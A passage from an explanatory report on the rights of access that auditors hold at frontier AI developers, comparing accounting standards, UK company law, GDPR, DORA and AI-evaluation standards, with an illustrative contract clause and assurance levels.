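# Auditors' contractual rights of access to AI developers' information, and their limits

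## What is an auditor's right of access, and where does its force come from?

An auditor's right of access is its entitlement to information, systems, premises or interviews at the organisation it audits. Auditors of company accounts have long had such rights, often from statute. Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) developers are newer, and what they may see usually depends on a private agreement with the developer. That agreement matters because most of the evidence about how a developer builds, tests and protects its models is confidential. Outsiders can put questions to a public chatbot, but they cannot see unpublished test results, models that only the company's staff use, or the record of who approved a release unless the company or the law lets them.

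In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessment of the most capable general-purpose AI systems as of December 2025. Most assessors had the same access as an ordinary user. The few with more access had it under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, whose terms regulators and the public could rarely read. Brundage and his co-authors judged that the rigorous auditing they envisage, based on deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist, although they counted a few recent assessments as audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels.

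### Three parties and a standard

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the rules that accountants follow when they audit something other than past financial results. Under the standard, every such engagement has at least three parties: the party responsible for the thing under examination (here, the AI developer), the auditor, and the people who will rely on the report. Those people can be regulators, business customers, investors, insurers and sometimes the general public.

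Who hires the auditor affects who owes it access. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, the audited organisation, the people relying on the report, or both together may hire the auditor. If a developer hires the auditor, it can promise access directly. If a bank that wants to buy the developer's model hires the auditor, the auditor has a contract only with the bank. The bank's own contract with the developer must then already include a promise to let an auditor in.

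The engagement contract, which accountants often call an engagement letter, sets out the audit's scope, access, fees, confidentiality and reporting. Assurance is the degree of confidence an audit's conclusion justifies in the report's readers, who did not see the evidence. They cannot repeat the auditor's checks, so their confidence can be no better founded than the evidence the auditor obtained.

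Some of that evidence consists only of the developer's representations. A representation is a formal statement by the audited organisation that something is true, such as a letter signed by its head of security stating that no customer data entered a model's training set. The auditor would have its own evidence if it searched the training set for customer data. Under the IAASB's standard, the auditor must always request a representation that the organisation has handed over all the relevant information it is aware of, and must test material representations against the other evidence it has found. Without a right of access, the auditor may have little evidence to test them against.

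An auditor verifies compliance by comparing what an organisation did with a standard, and the standard determines which records the auditor needs. If a law requires developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, the auditor needs the internal incident log, with its dates, and the reports that reached the authority. If a hospital's contract forbids the developer to train models on patient records, the auditor needs to trace where the training data came from. The standard may also be the developer's own frontier AI framework, its documented rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. If the framework forbids release before a certain test, the auditor needs the test result, the date of the test and the decision to release. Illinois will require annual audits of leading developers against their own frameworks, according to NYU Stern's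 *Show Your Work* (2026).

Some of these standards are easier to audit against than others. Under the IAASB rules, an auditor may presume that criteria laid down in law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. Criteria that an organisation designs for the occasion are not presumed suitable, and they are unsuitable if they would produce a report that misleads its readers. Vague descriptions of expectations are never suitable. NYU Stern gives an example from developers' published frameworks, a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input". Internal records could not show a breach of that statement, because a company that consults nobody still complies with it.

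Another weakness of auditing a company against its own rules is that a favourable finding shows only that the company followed the rules, not whether they were any good. Brundage and colleagues accept that verification has limited value where a company claims little. They also want auditors to judge developers against applicable law and industry best practice, which requires wider access.

### Depth of access

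AI researchers grade access to a model by how much of its internals the assessor can see. With black-box access, the assessor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the intermediate reasoning the model writes out before answering, or the probabilities it assigned to different words. White-box access covers all of the internals, including the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training details, documentation, logs and the organisation's records.

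For an audit of compliance, access to internal records and staff can matter more than access to the model's weights. The weights do not show who approved the model's release or whether a manager overruled the safety team. An auditor with full white-box access but no right to see minutes or interview staff could learn a great deal about the model but still be unable to tell whether the developer followed its framework.

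The vocabulary is also unsettled. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access in their glossary but exclude it in their table of access levels. If a contract grants "white-box access" without defining it, the parties could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the auditor may see the training data.

### Three sources of access

Most privileged access to AI developers rests on **a contract alone**. The auditor can insist only on what the developer has promised to provide. Professional standards do not add to these rights, because they bind the auditor and not its client. The IAASB suggests that an auditor seek the client's acknowledgement that it must provide all relevant information it knows of, any further information the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to people. This is only a request until the client agrees. The auditor is in its strongest position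 before it signs, because afterwards it has only an ordinary commercial promise to rely on. The IAASB's standard requires it to accept an assurance engagement only if it expects to obtain the evidence it needs, so it can make access a condition of taking the work.

A right of access can also come from a contract that the parties write themselves but in which a statute requires certain clauses. Under European data protection law, for example, a company that hands personal data to a supplier for processing must have a contract obliging the supplier to allow audits and inspections. The company enforces the clause as a term of the contract, and a regulator can act if the clause is missing. Unlike in a purely private bargain, the supplier cannot use its negotiating strength to remove the clause. The clause's value still depends on how precisely the legislature worded the minimum terms and on what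 the parties add to them.

Statute gives the auditor of a British company's accounts a right of access directly, so the auditor does not need to bargain for one. Under section 499 of the Companies Act 2006, the auditor may inspect the company's accounting records at any time, in whatever form they are kept, including the vouchers (the documents that support individual entries). It may also demand the information and explanations it thinks necessary for its duties. Because the auditor decides what is necessary, the company cannot refuse a request simply because it considers the information irrelevant.

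The duty to answer covers the company's officers and employees, anyone who holds its books, its subsidiaries incorporated in the United Kingdom, and those subsidiaries' own officers, employees and auditors. It also covers people who held any of these positions at the time in question, even if they have since left. A contract could hardly achieve this, because it binds those who sign it. A developer can promise that its present staff will talk to an auditor, but not that a safety researcher who resigned last year will.

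The right is weaker for foreign subsidiaries. Section 500, *Auditor's right to information from overseas subsidiaries*, lets the auditor require the British parent to obtain what the auditor reasonably needs, but the auditor cannot demand it directly from the subsidiary. The parent must take every step reasonably open to it. Both sections also exempt material under legal privilege, which protects certain legal advice and litigation material from compelled disclosure.

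Criminal penalties enforce the duty to answer. Under section 501, *Auditor's rights to information*, a person who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a statement that is misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular commits an offence and faces up to two years' imprisonment, a fine, or both. Failing to answer without delay is a separate offence, unless providing the information was not reasonably practicable, but the penalty is only a fine of up to level 3 on the five-level standard scale that British law uses for minor offences. To encourage frank answers, Parliament barred prosecutors from using what people tell the auditor as evidence against them, except in a prosecution under section 501.

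A company that withholds information from its auditor can still face consequences. According to the government's explanatory notes on *Sections 498 to 502* (2006), the auditor must report if it could not get all the information it needed. Section 501 also preserves any right the auditor has to ask a court to order compliance through an injunction.

Sections 499 to 501 help only the auditor of a company's accounts, for the purposes of that audit. A firm that a British developer hires to check its frontier AI framework is not the company's auditor in this sense, so it cannot use the Act to demand test results or model weights. The Act is a useful model for legislation, but a contract can only partly reproduce its three main elements: a right that doesn't depend on agreement, a duty on named people, and a penalty for deceiving the auditor. For example, the parties can agree that false statements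 are a breach of contract, but they cannot make them a crime.

### Why a private auditor cannot simply compel disclosure

A contract gives the auditor a claim against the developer. If the developer refuses to hand over a document, the auditor can ask a court to enforce the contract, but it cannot enter the building and take the document. In court, it must first show that the contract covered the document. Even if it wins, the court may award money instead of the document, and the auditor may have lost little money if the developer has paid its fee. The people who would have relied on the report have the most at stake, but they are usually not parties to the contract.

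Litigation is also slow by the industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors of frontier models rarely have more than a few weeks to work, and often have only days. A court order that arrives months later would concern a model the developer has already released and perhaps replaced. In practice, the auditor's remedy is therefore to report the missing information or withdraw. Even the auditor of a British company's accounts, who has a statutory right of access, depends on a court to make an unwilling company comply.

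Unlike an auditor relying on a contract, a regulator with compulsory power has legal authority to force disclosure, whether or not the developer agreed to it beforehand. It can, for instance, issue a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient must obey or contest in court, and it can pursue penalties for disobedience. But not every public body that examines AI models has relied on this power for access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested unreleased models, which Brundage and colleagues cite as an example of unusually deep access within a system where developers take part voluntarily.

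Brundage and colleagues nonetheless prefer private auditors under public oversight to audits by governments alone. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and that spreading the work avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. Under their plan, governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent or misleading audits. The right of access would matter more under this arrangement, because private auditors would have no power of their own to compel access.

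Researchers at the other end of the range have no engagement contract and work through a developer's public products. The contract they do accept, the terms of service, mainly restricts what users may do and does not entitle them to internal records or interviews. Some security research requires conduct that the terms prohibit, such as deliberately trying to defeat a product's safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues call for safe harbours, which would legally protect people who do such work in good faith. A safe harbour would not give researchers any access beyond what the public has. Still, many more people can do public research, and a researcher who needs nothing confidential from the developer has less reason to fear losing its favour.

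A right of access is of little use if the auditor is reluctant to press it, and an auditor under contract has two reasons to be reluctant. The developer often pays the auditor's fee, and always holds most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for work from the companies they examine may lean towards favourable findings, consciously or not. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it before Enron collapsed.

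Changing who pays would remove only part of this dependence. Brundage and colleagues consider having insurers, regulators or an industry levy fund the audits. An auditor paid by an insurer would have less reason to please the developer, but it would still need the developer's records and, for its next audit, the developer's next model. The developer also knows which models it has trained and which incidents it has logged, while an auditor cannot request the file on a training run it has never heard of. The representation that the developer has disclosed everything relevant is meant to close that gap, but it comes from the company whose disclosures the auditor is checking.

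## What must a contract say for the right of access to work?

An auditor needs a contractual right to demand the records it knows about and a promise from the developer to volunteer those the auditor doesn't know about. How useful these terms are depends on how the contract defines information, what purpose the information must serve, and who decides whether a request meets that purpose. Accountants, European legislators and AI evaluators have each drafted such terms, but they give the right to different people.

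### Who holds the right

Auditors of company accounts hold the right of access themselves. Under International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 210, an auditor must obtain three undertakings from the company's management before accepting the work. In the UK edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA UK 210* (2016), management must provide "all information of which management is aware that is relevant" to preparing the accounts, any "additional information that the auditor may request" for the audit, and "unrestricted access to persons within the entity" from whom the auditor "determines" it needs evidence.

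ISA 210 makes these undertakings a condition of the work, whereas ISAE 3000 only suggests them. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 210* (2009), an earlier edition, an auditor that cannot get the agreement must decline the engagement unless the law requires it to accept. ICAEW's *Agreeing the terms of audit engagements* explains that the agreement is needed because an audit can comply with the standards only if management accepts responsibility for making that possible.

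In some countries, a statute also backs the undertakings in ISA 210. A footnote in the British text, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, refers auditors to sections 499 and 500 of the Companies Act. The Australian version, the AUASB's *ASA 210*, cites section 312 of the Corporations Act 2001, which requires a company's officers to let the auditor see its books. An auditor who borrows ISA 210's wording to check a frontier AI framework gets the undertakings but not this statutory backing.

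European data protection law gives the right of access to the customer. Article 28(3)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when one organisation processes personal data on another's behalf, as when a developer's hosted model summarises a hospital's patient notes. The contract between them must oblige the developer to make available "all information necessary to demonstrate compliance" with Article 28, and to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections". The hospital may do the audit itself or appoint an auditor, but an appointed auditor relies on the hospital's right and cannot enforce it if the hospital drops the matter. The right also covers only the developer's duties in handling the hospital's data, so it would not help an auditor find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

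Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have stronger access rights under Article 30 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. These rights cover suppliers of digital services that support a firm's critical or important functions, which could include a developer whose model a bank uses to screen payments. The contract must grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the firm, a third party it appoints, and the financial regulator. Other contracts and the supplier's own policies must not impede those rights, so a developer could not turn away the bank's auditor by citing an internal confidentiality policy. If an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the parties may agree on another way of giving the firm assurance. AI developers could often have reason to ask for this, because many customers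 share the same models and servers.

AEF-1 is a minimum standard that Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI models, to apply to their own work. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, it calls for at least open-ended querying of the model, and ideally access to the model's internals. Evaluators should also have adequate computing power, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. A developer must provide these things only once it has agreed to them, so SecureBio, a forum member that tests models for biological risks, requests access under AEF-1. If it believes the access was insufficient, it says so in its public report.

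### "Relevant", "necessary" and who decides

Suppose a developer's framework forbids release until a test shows that the model gives no serious help with making a biological weapon. The developer runs the test four times, discards three runs as faulty and approves the model based on the fourth. The auditor asks for the three discarded runs.

How much access a promise of "all information" gives depends on the words that follow it. If the contract covers all information *relevant* to compliance with the framework, the auditor should get the discarded runs, since they bear on whether the fourth result was sound. If it covers only information *necessary* to establish compliance, the developer could argue that the fourth result and a memo explaining the exclusions are enough. "Reasonably necessary" weakens that argument, because the auditor would have to show that a sensible auditor would want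 the runs, but not that the audit would be impossible without them. The word "reasonably" also protects the developer against excessive requests, such as one for every log of every test it has run.

ISA 210's first undertaking is also limited to information "of which management is aware". If an engineer discarded the runs without telling a manager, management does not break its promise by failing to mention them. The auditor could still ask for the runs under the second undertaking, which has no such limit, but only if it had reason to suspect they existed.

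Who applies the test for access can matter more than the test itself. Under ISA 210, the auditor "determines" which people it needs to question. A contract might instead promise "such information as the developer considers relevant", and the auditor could then challenge little short of bad faith. Article 28 of the GDPR does not name anyone to decide what is "necessary", so the customer and the supplier can each hold to their own view until a court or regulator settles it. A compromise is to promise whatever "the auditor reasonably considers necessary". To refuse a request, the developer would then have to show that the auditor's view was unreasonable, and not just that it disagreed.

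Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose terms for assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They recommend that the developer grant any request for additional information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the assessor. As a general benchmark, they suggest parity of access with the staff who carry out similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. It is easier to check whether the internal risk team can open a file than whether an assessor needs it. But if a developer withholds information from its own risk team, parity with that team gives the assessor no right to it either.

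### Scope, people and time

Whether a request is relevant depends on the audit's purpose, so the clause has to define that purpose, preferably by naming the standard, the models and the period. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes some assessments that confirm a developer's claims and others that supplement its expertise. A biologist hired to supplement the developer's testing would have little basis for requesting board minutes, while an auditor confirming that the board approved a release would need them. A precise purpose can also restrict the auditor too much. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to adjust the scope as issues emerge, but an auditor whose contract names a single model cannot follow a problem into the next one unless the contract includes a procedure for adding models.

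The contract's list of materials the auditor can access is safest when it is open-ended, because a closed list excludes anything the drafters forgot. ISA 210 introduces its examples with "such as" and ends them with "other matters". Brundage and colleagues would include incident reports, decision logs and compute accounting, which tracks how the company used its computing power and can point to a training run that nobody mentioned.

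For models, the clause also has to specify the version. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. The clause should set a usage limit high enough for meaningful testing, since an auditor can learn little from ten queries a day.

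Interviews can supplement the documents because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, staff who build and run safety systems may know of practices and gaps that nobody has written down. The auditor should choose the interviewees, since a developer could pick the people least likely to reveal problems. The auditor should also be able to interview them without their manager present. ISA 210 covers only people "within the entity", so the contract has to mention contractors separately. The developer can at least promise to release former employees from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them talking.

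The duty to volunteer facts depends on whose knowledge counts. The parties could extend ISA 210's "management" to the heads of safety and security, or to everyone on their teams. They could also require the developer to hand over, on the first day, a register of all models above a certain size, all serious incidents and all exceptions to the framework. An auditor would find it easier to prove that the register was incomplete than that the developer failed to mention something "relevant".

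In a long engagement, the developer's duty to disclose information has to last throughout. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that the developer must report, such as a major increase in a model's capabilities or the failure of a safety control. They accept that many such events would be visible only inside the company, so the auditor would still depend on the developer to report them honestly and on time.

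The contract should give the developer a fixed number of working days to respond to each request. A duty to respond "promptly" may suit an audit that takes most of a year, but an assessor with three weeks on site could lose a week to a single slow reply. The contract can also extend the audit by the length of any delay. Without that term, extra time depends on the developer's goodwill. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, planned to spend two days at OpenAI in 2026 investigating an incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, they spent six because OpenAI agreed to further visits.

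The records must also still exist when the auditor asks for them. If a developer's systems automatically delete chat messages and logs, the contract should require it to suspend deletion of anything in scope from the day it signs. The contract should also specify what happens to the auditor's own notes. A developer may want the auditor to destroy them when the work ends, but the auditor would then struggle to defend its report if the developer later disputed it. One solution Charnock and colleagues list is escrow, in which a third party keeps the notes.

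Some of the evidence may be held by companies that did not sign the engagement contract, such as a subsidiary that trains models abroad, a cloud provider that holds the access logs, or a contractor that prepared training data. A developer can promise access on behalf of subsidiaries it controls, but with suppliers it can promise only to use its rights against them, so it first needs audit clauses in its supply contracts. The GDPR addresses this by requiring a processor to impose the same data protection obligations on any subcontractors that handle the data, which extends the duty to accept audits to them.

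### Protections for both sides

A developer has more reason to open its records if it knows what the auditor may do with them. A clause can restrict the auditor to using the information for the audit, which bars it from passing secrets to a rival client or training its own models on them. The clause must still let the auditor consult its specialists and write its report. Charnock and colleagues also propose that the assessor warn the developer of court orders where the law allows, and that the contract expressly preserve whistleblowing rights. The auditor may also want to limit how the developer uses the auditor's material. SecureBio prohibits developers from training on any part of its tests, since a model that has already seen the questions would produce misleading results.

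Security conditions affect how much the auditor sees in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, vetting of assessors, escorts in some areas, and logs of assessors' activity. They also argue that a ban on taking copies away can support broader access on site. But the logs conflict with a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues, who do not want the developer to be able to observe or influence the auditor's tests because it could then prepare its models for them. The contract could address both concerns by letting only the developer's security team read the logs, and only to investigate a suspected leak.

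Liability terms can determine who is willing to do the work. Stolen model weights could be worth far more than a small non-profit owns, so making auditors liable without limit for leaks, though it seems fair, would tend to leave the field to large firms. Keeping a choice of auditors may require a liability cap backed by insurance. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without that promise, they argue, assessors have a reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

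Brundage and colleagues call for rapid escalation and independent mediation when the parties disagree about a particular request, so that disputes don't hold up the audit. But a mediator can only help the parties to agree, and a developer that benefits from delay may not want to. The contract could instead name an expert to make a binding decision within days. Either way, the parties need to choose the mediator or expert before a dispute arises.

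A termination clause can undo all the others if it lets the developer end the contract at any time without giving a reason, because the developer can then do so as soon as the auditor finds something serious. Adan and colleagues, who studied twelve African AI evaluation projects, counted evaluators as controlling a resource only if its provider could not withdraw it at will. By that standard, an auditor does not control its access if the developer can end the contract at will.

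A client may also try to weaken the terms during the audit. In financial auditing, ISA 210 forbids the auditor to accept changed terms without reasonable justification. If management won't let the original audit continue, the FRC requires the auditor to withdraw where the law permits, and to consider whether it has a duty to inform the company's owners or regulators. An AI auditor can do the same only if its contract's confidentiality terms let it disclose that it withdrew and why.

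### An illustrative clause

The clause below is illustrative and not taken from a real contract. Separate schedules would contain the security rules, interview arrangements, permitted uses and liability cap.

> (1) The Developer shall give the Auditor access to all information, systems, premises and staff that the Auditor reasonably considers necessary to establish whether the Developer complied with its Frontier AI Framework during the Audit Period. (2) "Information" includes drafts, unredacted versions, decision records, and work messages on any channel that the Developer or its subsidiaries control. (3) The Developer shall disclose, without waiting for a request, any fact known to its directors or its safety or security staff that could change the Auditor's conclusion. (4) The Auditor may run tests of its own design on any model, released or unreleased, to which the Framework applies,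 including tests that require access to the weights. The weights shall remain on the Developer's systems. (5) The Developer shall meet each request within five working days. It may withhold material only where the law forbids disclosure, where legal privilege applies, or where disclosure would create a specific security risk that the controls in Schedule 1 cannot adequately reduce. It shall give its reasons in writing. (6) If the parties disagree about a request, the expert named in Schedule 2 shall decide within five working days, and the decision shall bind both parties. (7) The Developer shall preserve all information covered by clause (1) until one year after the Auditor's report. It may suspend access only to contain a breach of Schedule 1.

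### Three requests

The auditor first asks for the unredacted safety case, which is the developer's structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a model was safe enough to release. The developer offers the published version, which omits several pages on biological risks. Paragraph 2 covers "unredacted versions", so the developer cannot argue that it owes only the published document. The auditor must still reasonably consider the missing pages necessary. It can do so if the framework made the release depend on the safety case, because the people who approved the release presumably relied on the full text.

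Paragraph 5 is then the developer's only defence. To rely on it, the developer would have to show that the risk remains too high even if a vetted auditor reads the sensitive pages on a company laptop in a supervised room.

ISA 210's first undertaking, adapted to the framework, would probably cover the whole document, since it is relevant and management knew of it. A hospital's auditor relying on the GDPR could insist only on any pages needed to show how the developer handles the hospital's data. AEF-1's minimum of open-ended queries concerns the model, so an evaluator whose contract granted only that minimum could not demand the document.

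Next, the auditor wants the safety staff's internal messages. Paragraph 2 covers "work messages", so the developer cannot argue that chat is too informal to count as a record. The words "reasonably considers necessary" in paragraph 1 limit how many messages the auditor gets. If the auditor asks for everything forty people wrote in a year, the expert would probably find the request unreasonable. It has a much better case if it asks for messages about one release sent in the fortnight before approval, particularly if the minutes record no objections but an interviewee remembers several.

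Charnock and colleagues warn that messaging channels mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business, so the developer may have to filter the messages before assessors see them, and data protection law may require it. They also warn that employees may move sensitive discussions to places that assessors cannot observe. Paragraph 2 covers only channels that the developer or its subsidiaries control, so it would not cover a conversation on the employees' own phones. Under paragraph 3, the developer would still have to disclose an important fact from that conversation, because its safety staff know it. ISA 210's first undertaking would not require disclosure if no manager knew the fact.

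Finally, the auditor asks for a copy of an unreleased model's weights, to check the developer's claim that outsiders could not easily train away its safeguards. The last sentence of paragraph 4 rules this out, because it requires the weights to stay where they are. But paragraph 4 also allows "tests that require access to the weights", so the auditor can retrain a copy of the model on the developer's machines and see whether the safeguards survive. Without those words, the developer could offer only ordinary queries and argue that it had allowed the auditor to test the model.

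AEF-1 would leave the auditor in a weaker position, because it treats access to internals as the ideal but sets open-ended querying as the minimum. A bank's auditor with a DORA clause could cite a right to "unrestricted" access. However, DORA's right to take copies covers relevant documentation, and a file of model weights is hardly documentation. The developer could also propose an alternative form of assurance, arguing that the same model serves other customers.

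The words "whether or not the Developer has released it" extend paragraph 4 to unreleased models, but only those "to which the Framework applies". If the framework takes effect only when the developer prepares a model for sale, the auditor would have no right to test a model that staff use internally before then.

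## How does access change what an audit can establish?

An auditor can reach conclusions only about what it could examine. If its contract covers only the models a developer sells, it can report whether those releases followed the framework, but it has no basis for an opinion on models that staff use internally. Access also affects how firm a conclusion can be. An auditor who sees only a written rule that every model must pass a test before release can confirm that the rule exists, but not whether anyone follows it.

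*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outsider could check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. It leaves the question of whether the framework is adequate to a separate kind of review.

They also sort a reviewer's evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed representations, concerns how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as process documents and approval emails, concerns how it carries out those intentions. Operational evidence comes from watching and questioning the people who do the work, and technical evidence comes from the models, logs and computer systems.

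Structural documents are easy to hand over and contain few secrets, so Homewood and colleagues base their "minimalist" review on them. They accept that this review would give little assurance of actual compliance, because the reviewer would have no logs or internal messages to check the documents against.

### Whether a rule exists and whether anyone followed it

Developers typically commit to testing a model before release, securing its weights and escalating serious incidents to senior staff. The table gives examples of evidence for each commitment.

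| Commitment | Evidence that the rule exists | Evidence that the developer followed it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The framework; the test procedure; a chart naming who approves releases | Test results dated before the approval; the approval record; the auditor's own repeat of some tests | The developer may have released a different version from the one it tested |
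| Secure the weights | The security policy; the list of staff allowed to reach the weights | Access logs that match the list; the auditor's failed attempt to reach the weights from an ordinary staff account | The developer may have left some copies of the weights off its inventory |
| Escalate incidents | The escalation protocol; the on-call rota | Timed records of incidents, matched to the messages that informed senior staff; a rehearsal that the auditor watches | Staff may not have recorded some incidents at all |

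For the testing commitment, a test report shows that the developer ran the test, but the result could not have stopped the release unless the report predates the approval. The auditor also has to confirm which version the developer tested, since a genuine report on the wrong version would prove little.

An auditor can check whether the safeguards on a model's weights operated. It can hardly prove that nobody stole a copy, because a skilled thief might leave no trace in the logs. A careful auditor would therefore report that the developer restricted access as promised, not that the weights are secure.

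Incident escalation is even harder to audit, because a log of escalated incidents contains only the cases in which somebody followed the rule. To find incidents that staff failed to escalate, the auditor needs a separate source, such as customer complaints, engineers' messages or automatic alerts, and must then check whether each serious case reached senior staff.

Before gathering any of this evidence, the reviewer must turn the commitment into something it can check. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the developer's objective is to keep a safety case accurate after release. They list five controls for this objective, each marked yes or no: naming two people to monitor the safety case, maintaining an incident escalation protocol and a system for sorting user feedback, reviewing threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release.

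Some of these controls require less documentation than others. A single document can show that an escalation protocol exists, but an auditor would expect four dated records a year for quarterly reviews. A developer could have all five controls and still have an outdated safety case, so the auditor should compare the safety case with the current model as well as checking the controls.

Homewood and colleagues also consider grading each process on a five-level maturity scale. The target is often the third level, where the company has fully defined the process and follows it consistently. A reviewer could not judge consistency from a policy document, so this method also requires access to records of what staff did over time. Interviews would help, but employees may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a release.

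### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level and duration | Access | Main methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance: a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written representations | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take sophisticated work to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
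| AAL-2, moderate assurance: months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety cases; samples of training logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use | Repeating a sample of the developer's tests; confirming that the audited model is the one in use; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
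| AAL-3, high assurance: several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous access to safety-related messages | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; material misrepresentations | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
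| AAL-4, very high assurance: continuous | Full access for several independently selected teams; short-notice inspections of facilities | Verification of the hardware itself; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography behind the logs |

The levels also differ in how much the auditor relies on what the developer tells it. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, but still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, it verifies every material part of the safety case itself, and its remaining assumptions concern its monitoring tools and the honesty of at least one auditor. AAL-4 is meant to remain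 reliable even if a well-funded company is determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

These differences limit what each auditor can responsibly write. After three weeks of queries, an AAL-1 auditor could report that it found no evidence that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the developer followed its release procedure for a particular model. An auditor would have to work at AAL-3 to state that there had been no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. If an AAL-1 auditor stated this, it would only be repeating the developer's claim.

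The higher levels extend access to the whole company because an audit can be right about one part and misleading about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine a well-protected public chatbot and never learn of an internal tool with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. After the audit, the developer might loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool, which would change the risk even though the model stayed the same. A thief could also bypass even strong protections on the public product by copying the weights from a poorly secured server and running the model without filters.

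The table's entries are the authors' judgements, not measured detection rates. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow during 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that some professions would not count work as limited as AAL-1 as an audit.

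### Access to the model

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade access for a narrower purpose, which is to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. An auditor needs this kind of evidence to check a developer's own test results. Each of their three access levels combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

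- **AL1** consists of black-box access and minimal information. Evaluators can query the model, including versions without safety training, and receive a list of safeguards and brief assertions about the developer's internal tests. It might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** consists of grey-box access and substantial information. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, and learn how the developer ran its tests and how well its filters perform. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities.
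- **AL3** consists of white-box access and comprehensive information. Evaluators can inspect and alter the model's internal workings and read the full internal test reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces both false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, in which they overestimate one. With black-box access, evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If the model never gives a dangerous answer, it may lack the ability, it may have been trained to refuse, or nobody may have found the right question. Fine-tuning can help to separate these explanations by drawing out abilities that the model does not normally show. They also cite research in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered behaviour that ordinary queries had missed.

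More access also reduces false positives. A model may produce one alarming answer by chance, and an evaluator with more time can repeat the test to see how often that happens. Log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word, can also give a more precise estimate of that frequency than a handful of answers.

With a fixed amount of evidence, evaluators who raise the alarm more readily usually miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Extra evidence can reduce both errors, so the argument for access is stronger than a simple call for caution. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments to support the claim that access reduces missed dangers, but for false alarms they mostly reason from what extra time and context would allow.

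Deeper access, such as permission to fine-tune a model, helps little if evaluators cannot finish the work before release. The external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

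Papers on this subject define some terms differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Homewood and colleagues use "false positive" for a company that a reviewer wrongly judges compliant, whereas Charnock and colleagues use it for a false alarm about a model. "Few false positives" would therefore mean nearly opposite things in the two papers. Access labels also vary. Brundage and colleagues list logits, the raw scores behind a model's choice of each word, under the black-box access of AAL-1, but Charnock and colleagues classify them as grey-box.

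### What a sample can show

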